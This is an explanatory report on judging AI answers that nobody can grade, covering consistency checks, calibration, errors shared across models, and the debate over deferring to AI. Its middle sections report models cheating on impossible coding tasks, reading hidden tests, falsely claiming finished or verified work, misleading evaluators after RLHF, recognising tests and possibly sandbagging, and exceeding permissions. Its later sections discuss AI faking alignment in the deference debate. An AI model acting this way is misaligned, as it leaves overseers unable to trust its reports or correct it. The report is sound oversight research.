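Language models failed checks that were more obvious. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to recommend bail after Fluri and colleagues added crimes to a defendant's criminal record.

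A model that fails a consistency check has made an error, but passing proves very little about whether its answers are right. Suppose an overseer gives a model 100 statements and their 100 opposites, and asks whether each is true. In 10 pairs, the model gives the same answer to both statements, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong. In the other 90 pairs, the two answers are either both right or both wrong. The model's accuracy on the 200 questions could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

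Consistency might still be a useful guide to accuracy if models that contradict themselves less are also right more often. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this using forecasts about events that had already happened but were too recent for the models to have read about. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a model gives two rival parties each a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

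They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts. The table shows some of the correlations for questions from forecasting websites and for questions based on news articles. A correlation near 1 means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
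| Opposites check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU college questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional probability check tests whether a forecaster's estimates follow the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Results on this check predicted forecasting accuracy better than the models' error rates on MMLU, which need an answer key. The opposites check tests whether the estimated chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. On news questions, forecasters that did better on this check tended to be slightly less accurate.

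These correlations come from a small group of forecasters based on eight language models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore also tried making a forecaster more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its forecasts to remove the contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

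For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the opposites check perfectly, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but its forecasts are useless. It fails the conditional probability check, because it gives a 50% chance that both events will happen when its other answers imply 25%. An overseer should therefore use several checks and be wary of a model whose developers trained it to pass them.

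Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. An overseer can use them to measure forecasters' consistency now, but she will have to wait to find out whether the more consistent ones were right.

### Stated confidence

A well-calibrated model would give the overseer an estimate of its accuracy directly. If its confidence in 200 ungraded answers averaged 90%, she could expect about 180 of them to be right. But she can measure its calibration only on questions she can grade, so she needs to know whether it stays calibrated on the others.

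Baek and colleagues tested image classifiers on new kinds of pictures and found that the classifiers' average confidence was an unreliable estimate of their accuracy. The estimate was off by an average of 2 to 13 percentage points in nine comparisons and 66 points in another.

Researchers usually try to improve a model's confidence estimates by learning a correction from graded answers. For example, if the model is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the correction changes 90% to 70%. Researchers often measure success by the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

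*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested whether such corrections carry over between easy and hard arithmetic problems. A correction learned on GSM8K, the easier set, consistently improved calibration on GSMHard, but one learned on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K, perhaps because it lowered the model's confidence too much. An overseer would usually need to apply a correction learned on easy questions to hard ones, which is the direction that worked. But the paper tested this on only one pair of arithmetic datasets, and the model may still not have been well calibrated after the improvement.

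Corrections carry over less well when the new questions differ more from the training questions. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that corrections carried over fairly well between two sets of trivia and science questions, but less well to or from a set about obscure people and things. When the training and test questions came from different sets, the paper's method reduced calibration error by about 14 points on average. However, it hardly improved the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An overseer would get a better estimate of how many answers were right, but little extra help in finding the wrong ones.

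Some methods learn to read confidence from a model's internal state. According to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), these methods generalise reasonably well to new questions in the same subject but not consistently across subjects, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit in transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

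*CALIBER* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training two models to give better confidence figures on mathematics problems. On both GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and TriviaQA, this training produced a lower calibration error than the best competing method of a similar kind. The models were still noticeably miscalibrated on these unfamiliar questions.

A method for estimating confidence that is well calibrated on familiar questions may not be the best one for unfamiliar questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from how often a model's own answers agree. One version was well calibrated on the kind of question used to develop it, but on a different set of mathematics problems it did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities. The method's mathematical guarantee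 no longer applies once the kind of question changes.

### Errors that models share

All of these checks can miss an error that many models make consistently and with high confidence. Suppose a widely copied web page gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, and several models learned from the copies. They all give the same wrong dose, so agreement is high. Each model repeats it however the overseer words the question, and calculates a matching weekly total, so consistency checks find nothing wrong. Each is also 97% confident, and adjusting that figure based on other questions wouldn't help if the models are usually right when they are that confident.

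Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

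Some of this similarity comes from the questions, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make certain wrong options tempting. But models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, also found that mistakes became more similar as ability rose.

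Shared errors can inflate a model's score when another model does the grading. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as the answer key. Each strong model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

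A correlation of 0.56 between two models' errors makes their agreement much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model answers about 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. An answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 6.6% of the time if the correlation is 0.56.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

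effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models can increase this effective number of judges, since weak and strong models tend to err on different questions. A group of 11 strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

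Errors in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation. If the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong, and each judge independently gets 4% of questions wrong. The measured correlation would be about 0.46, even though the judges' real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation for a group of weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels mattered less.

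Combining more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but an overseer without an answer key could not have reliably identified it.

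Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. Any method that chooses one of the models' answers must fail on these problems. With only 330 problems tested, the true rate of such shared failures could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Chen also estimated this rate from the correlations between pairs of models and got only 2.3%. An overseer who knew how often each pair of models failed together could therefore underestimate how often all of them fail together.

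Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures, because with enough models, at least one is likely to guess the right option. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model failed the same 12.7% of them. That figure depends on grading by AI judges.

Using models from different developers doesn't always make their errors more independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to the researchers' expectation, a checker from another model family didn't share fewer errors with the model it was meant to correct. The mistakes of a Gemma model and the larger of two Qwen models were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. The most useful pairs combined a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that gave verdicts readily. An overseer could look for such pairs by grading some of the models'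 answers, but only on questions she can check.

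## Observed behaviour when a task cannot be done or checked

The wrong answers described so far mostly look like accidents that become more common on hard or unfamiliar questions. Training may also leave errors concentrated where graders are weakest, because developers train models on graders' verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. An overseer with the same weaknesses would miss these errors.

### How grading selects errors

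If a model gets 100 of 1,000 training questions wrong and its grader catches 80 of the errors, she records an accuracy of 92% when the true figure is 90%. Training makes the kind of error she catches rarer, because those answers earn low scores, but it does nothing to remove the 20 errors she misses, which score as well as right answers.

If training removes nine-tenths of the errors the grader catches and none of the rest, 28 errors remain. The model's true accuracy rises from 90% to 97.2%, but the grader sees only 8 of the 28 errors and records 99.2%. The true error rate goes from 1.25 times the measured rate to 3.5 times.

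Training can make the errors that a reviewer misses more common. When a model can't find the right answer, a convincing wrong one may score better than an admission of failure, and training then reinforces it. This can happen without any intention to mislead.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same process to affect research by AI agents. Training optimises agents' work for human approval more strongly than human researchers' work is optimised for it, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Reviewers may also miss a mistake because no person would make it. For example, an agent might include the word "scheming" in a test file's name, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

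### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators.

One model answered questions about the long passages in QuALITY, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Human evaluators judged whether the answers and programs were correct, without seeing the researchers' answer key or full set of tests. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

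The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other using a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

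| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed, so an overseer who tracked approval would have greatly overestimated the progress. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed randomly between the two answers.

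After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set. A wrong program from before training passed 58% of the full set, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

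When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain why they were misled.

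The researchers also tried to detect wrong answers with a probe. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models. This is a reason to be cautious about the "quirky" models described earlier, because experimenters planted their errors too.

The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can operate under ordinary training. But the models had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages don't indicate how often people approve a 2026 model's mistakes.

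### Tasks with no honest solution

Testers can avoid relying on a grader's judgement by setting an impossible task, because any claim to have completed it is false, however convincing the work looks.

Anthropic has given its Claude models coding tasks that have no honest solution and measured how often they tried to cheat the code's tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 from its system card, the safety report published with the model. The technology site AllThings.How reports the same rate and a drop to 12.5% when the prompt told the model not to cheat.

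| Model | No special instruction | Instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, the 95% interval for a rate of 45% would run from about 29% to 62%. Chance could easily explain the gap between 45% and 37.5%, but much less plausibly the drop from 45% to 12.5%.

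Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking* reports that, on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, this instruction lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a related test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo counted false claims and Anthropic counted attempts to cheat, so the 29% and the 45% don't show which company's model is more honest.

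For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to real ChatGPT conversations, and used another model to check the replies for misbehaviour. Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, though such actions remained rare.

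In one case from OpenAI's internal use, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. It had done neither. The script inserted the known answer, so the draft's result was correct but its account of how the result was obtained was false.

Anthropic's models show signs of improvement on a related fault, leaving flawed code unreported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely to do this than any previous model.

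### When cheating enters the track record

Cheating can make a track record hard to interpret even when every recorded answer is right. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

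METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how those attempts count:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
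|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on detecting cheating, because an attempt with undetected cheating counts as a success.

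The overseer could face the same choice with her own records. In the earlier example, the model got 89 of her 100 hard questions right. Suppose she discovers that it copied 60 of those 89 answers from an answer key file. If she counts the 60 as successes, its accuracy on hard questions is 89%. If she leaves them out, it is 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, and if she counts them as failures, it is 29%. Of the 200 questions she can't grade, 180 are hard, so she would expect the model to get about 180, 150 or 72 of the 200 right, depending on how she counts.

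The first forecast is wrong because the ungraded questions have no answer key to find. The second may be too high if the model looked for the key mainly when it was stuck, since the 40 remaining questions would then be the easier ones. The third may be too low because the model might have solved some of the 60 without the key.

### Models that recognise tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes includes remarks that the task looks like a test or guesses about how it will be graded. According to OpenAI, Apollo found fairly clear remarks of this kind in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, respectively.

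Such remarks can make a good result hard to interpret. One of Apollo's tests checks whether a model will underperform on purpose when it has an incentive to score below 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6%, which looks honest, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs of recognising a test, and some of it mentioned a "sandbagging/deception eval". There were no such signs when Apollo removed the incentive. The model may have no tendency to underperform, or it may only avoid doing so when it recognises this kind of test.

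An overseer's forecast assumes that the model answers graded and ungraded questions the same way. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on questions that look like tests and 85% of the time on others. Grading another 10,000 test questions would help the overseer estimate the 98% more precisely, but she would learn nothing about the 85%. The human simulator from the vault example would cause a similar problem even without recognising any test.

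A model might behave differently when a question reveals whether its answer will be checked. An evaluator can partly guard against this by collecting answers from ordinary use and choosing at random which to grade. But this works only for questions she can grade. If the wording of a question shows that nobody can check the answer, the model could still behave differently on that question.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakes a real situation for a toy environment. In OpenAI's tests, references to grading or monitoring appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning far more often on impossible coding tasks than in the simulated conversations, where they were extremely rare. Tests built from real use may therefore be a better guide to ordinary behaviour than artificial ones.

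These rates are based only on what a model writes down. When OpenAI had another model read Sol's reasoning on impossible coding tasks, that model missed more of the false claims than it had for GPT-5.5. Sol's reasoning often treated a broken tool as a temporary problem or included a plan to disclose it, and the false claim appeared only in the final reply. Anthropic also lists preliminary evidence that Opus 4.8 internally represents being graded without mentioning it, though the company judged that awareness of tests and graders had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

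### Faults that testers caught

Ordinary checks uncovered most of these cases. Testers read transcripts, ran automatic monitors and looked at how a program had passed its tests. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch. METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults were so overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

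However, testers can only report the faults they find, so known cases make faults look easy to find. METR warns that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. The measured rate would fall whether training had removed the behaviour or hidden it.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Transformer reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned much more often than Sol's that it was being tested, and that Apollo considered its own tests of Astra less informative for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*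 (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The results from impossible tasks may also exaggerate how often models cheat or make false claims in ordinary work, because a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour. But Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, which people can complete honestly.

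How much this matters to the overseer depends on how many of her tasks the model can't do. If it falsely claimed success on 29% of those tasks, and there were 10 of them among her 200, she would receive about three false claims. If there were 100, she would receive about 29 and have no way to pick them out.

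## What overseers infer, and the dispute over deferring

### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Most people who use AI judge it informally, by watching a model answer some questions and forming an impression of what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset has 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

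For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which ones would change people's estimates. On 492 new pairs, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore extrapolate in fairly consistent ways.

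People react more to a model's mistakes than to its successes. By the small model's estimates, a wrong answer changes what people expect on another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. If an AI model gets an easy question about colours right, people expect no more of it in chemistry, but if it gets the question wrong, they are more likely to change their minds. This makes sense for human students, who seldom get hard questions right after getting easy ones wrong. It is a poorer guide to AI models, since Kordi and colleagues found only a weak relation between what people find hard and what models find hard.

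Some of the participants' extrapolations were wrong even between similar questions. They became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after seeing it calculate an economic quantity correctly, but Meta's Llama-2-70b got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. And it correctly named what Hume thought morality was based on but failed to identify which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act.

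Such mistakes can make a better model less reliable in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that people learn first. A user who understands A's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers all of them correctly. After seeing B solve a multivariable problem, she assumes it can do single-variable calculus too. She asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets 100 of the 300 wrong.

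To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the probability people assign to the answer being right. The weight α is higher for users who want to avoid wrong answers. A user with weight α relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a weight of 99 describes someone who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

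| Model | User who wants to be 50% sure | User who wants to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested for the less cautious user and the worst for the more cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with the small model's predictions used in place of people's beliefs. The scores themselves are more worrying than the ranking. With a weight of 99, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means people gave those wrong answers a roughly 60% chance of being right.

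The participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates. An overseer may have graded 1,000, so she can estimate the model's overall accuracy much better. But she still has to judge which new questions resemble the ones she graded, and the two football puzzles would have looked alike to her too.

### Researching an answer before accepting it

An overseer might instead research each answer before relying on it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how much this helps. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each question, they read the model's answer and explanation, then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI help.

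Each freelancer spent about 16 hours on research, and their final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers would have done at least as well by accepting all of them without checking them. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers, but the list made no clear difference.

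After their research, both groups became more confident in the model's 12 wrong answers as well as its 36 right ones. Some extra confidence was reasonable, since the model was usually right, but research should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and becoming more confident in both doesn't do that. The title refers to people's tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Laziness is a less likely explanation, because the later participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and still did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

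In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 in a chat. The participants were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers before the chat made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

These results also cast doubt on the trial by Bowman and colleagues in which people with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data and found that, on the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that the successful participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. This strategy would raise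 accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake in an unfamiliar subject, and it would help less as models came to know everything the participants knew.

### Extending trust in small steps

Experts knew the answers to all of these questions. Research whose results nobody can grade is a harder case, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether to rely on AI for it. Joshua Clymer, who also worked on the GENIES experiments, argued for doing so in February 2025. In his view, people need to build only one AI system that would do the remaining safety research at least as well and as safely as they would, and that system could then build and check its own successor. People would not have to solve the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than themselves.

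He judges AI agents against human researchers, who make mistakes, leak secrets and approve work they haven't read properly, so keeping humans in charge isn't automatically safer. If thousands of AI agents are producing research faster than anyone can follow, a person who still approves it may contribute nothing to safety.

Each handover involves a distribution shift, because the new system will do harder work than anyone tested it on. Clymer proposes keeping each shift small. As an example, Clymer imagines developers training an AI to imitate a top researcher doing three months of work. Many copies of it then build and test an imitation that can do six months of work, which builds one that can do a year, and so on, so that seven doublings would extend three months to 32 years.

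Small errors might add up over the seven steps. Clymer compares the system to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small nudge but falls out after a large one. If each step adds one unit of error and nobody corrects any of it, there are seven units after seven steps. If the AI systems halve the accumulated error at every step, less than one unit remains after each correction. Clymer doesn't claim to know that real systems would behave like this, but he argues that AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could.

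The scheme depends on the systems noticing their errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that it could even start. He granted that people can train an AI to find solutions they can recognise as correct. But he argued that if they can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, they will reward the bad ones too, and the AI will learn to exploit their mistakes.

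Yudkowsky's example was the Open Philanthropy foundation, which he accused of wrongly expecting human-level AI only around 2050. He imagined that in 2020 the foundation had wanted an AI that would tell it if this view rested on social conformity, but could train the AI only on the foundation's own material and judgements. He said that whenever the foundation held an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges gave the prize to someone who reassured them. He asked how those judges' approval could ever produce an AI with better views than theirs. Other readers objected that 2050 was the middle of a very wide range of estimates, but the example works just as well with any other mistaken belief that the judges share.

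### Where the two sides part

Clymer replied to this objection in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He calls it "garbage-in, garbage-out" and credits it to Yudkowsky and the researcher John Wentworth. He proposes grading how an AI reaches its conclusions, such as whether it changes its mind appropriately in response to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Graders would work on questions where they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. An AI that had learned to improve its beliefs this way could end up with better beliefs than its graders.

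In the replies to that post, a critic answered that good reasoning is also hard to grade. An AI could learn to write text that looks open-minded and careful, and ranking such texts by the actual quality of their reasoning would again take time and expertise. Another critic pointed out that "slop", the critics' word for the work they fear, means work with subtle faults that a reader has trouble telling apart from good work, rather than obviously bad work.

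A different critic argued that some long projects can't be built out of short ones, because some problems don't divide. Many researchers with three months each can't always do what one could do in six. Clymer conceded that his illustration was probably inefficient. He expected early systems to gain most of their ability from tasks that can be checked automatically, and then to get some training on tasks that are hard to grade. The critic restated the plan as training an AI on questions that are easy to verify and hoping that it also does well on one that isn't. Clymer called this roughly right, but put more weight on the final training step.

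He thinks the hope is reasonable if the AI is honestly trying to do its job when the handover begins. An AI that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would probably have been faking, so the main task for human researchers is to detect or prevent faking. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked what researchers should do once they detect it. If they train the AI until the warning signs disappear, they may have removed the faking or only taught the AI to hide it, and they mostly can't tell which.

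One reader suggested using the detector only to reject models, never to train them. Suppose 50 out of 100 models fake good behaviour, and the detector catches 40 of them. Rejecting those 40 leaves 50 honest models and 10 fakers, so a remaining model has a 17% chance of being a faker. If the developers had instead trained all the fakers to pass, the chance would still be 50%. But the result depends on how common faking is before the test. If 95 of the 100 models are fakers, 19 fakers and 5 honest models pass, so 79% of the models that pass are fakers.

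Clymer and his critics agree that the whole chain fails if the first AI is untrustworthy. Yudkowsky doesn't believe anyone could train a model to imitate a researcher like him without the model becoming dangerous. Clymer accepts that this might happen by default, but he thinks experiments can reveal when faking occurs and which training methods avoid it. Habryka thinks this is the central difficulty and that ordinary trial and error can't solve it, because researchers may be fooling themselves about the results.

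Ruling out faking may not be enough, either. One critic imagined putting a kind and well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. The musician's policies could be disastrous even if the kindness was real, because the new job requires skills that the old one never tested. An AI can likewise be sincere in every test and still make bad decisions on problems unlike any it has faced.

### A proxy that nobody can validate

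Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute set aside deliberate sabotage and ask whether honest AI agents could still produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. They distinguish the true task, which is the one people want an agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In the earlier example, designing honesty experiments is the true task and predicting the results of existing honesty tests is the proxy.

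Predicting the results of existing tests can be no better a proxy than the tests themselves. If polite but dishonest models often pass existing honesty tests, an agent that predicts the results perfectly has learned to predict politeness. Someone would have to grade the agent's experimental designs to notice the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about performance dropping between training and ordinary use, because developers can keep training an agent as it works. But more training on the proxy doesn't help if the proxy is the wrong task.

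They see two ways to validate a proxy. One is for people to become better at grading the true task, for example by dividing it into parts that are easier to judge. Some of the parts would still need judgement, and someone would have to combine the results, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of clearing a new model as safe when it is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous model is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every study clear the model, that chance is at least 20%.

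The other way is to understand generalization well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, without grading the true task. Bowkis and colleagues credit this idea to Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research. Such a science would still have to rest on experiments whose results people can grade. It could apply to tasks people can't grade if the same laws hold there, just as physics can predict what happens inside a star.

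Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the parts of alignment research that resemble biology or physics, where experiments and formal methods help people judge new ideas. Einstein's relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. He is more worried about work that resembles philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where human judgement has a poorer record. A critic replied that even ordinary science contains a judgement people can't check. The critic argued that a scientist can usually confirm an AI's report that an analysis overlooks a specific important idea, but can't confirm a report that it overlooks nothing. Carlsmith answered that, provided the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, companies face a similar problem when they ask it for better ways to build AI, and they have strong reasons to solve it.

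Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong experiments, described the spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues use. They also cite him when they report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training agents for fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. AI agents recovered almost all of a performance gap in 2026, but a server holding the right answers scored every attempt, so their success doesn't contradict that report.

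Bowkis and colleagues also describe how to use research projects that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff as stand-ins. An agent would get the notes, code and intermediate documents from partway through a project and continue the work. The researchers would then compare its performance with what people achieved. They could also train agents on several different proxies and see which best prepared them for the real projects. More finished projects would be available for testing older, weaker models, but a proxy that works for a weak model may not work for a strong one.

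Clymer proposes nearly the same test, withholding everything published after 2020 to see how much later alignment research an AI can rediscover. A good result would support relying on AI for similar research. But the test would leave out problems that nobody has solved and results whose value nobody has recognised.

### Testing an AI before deferring to it

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed plan for such tests in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing a strategy. He thinks this would be very dangerous, and he would much prefer to have more time. But if developers can't slow down, he thinks deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the task requires is probably the best option left.

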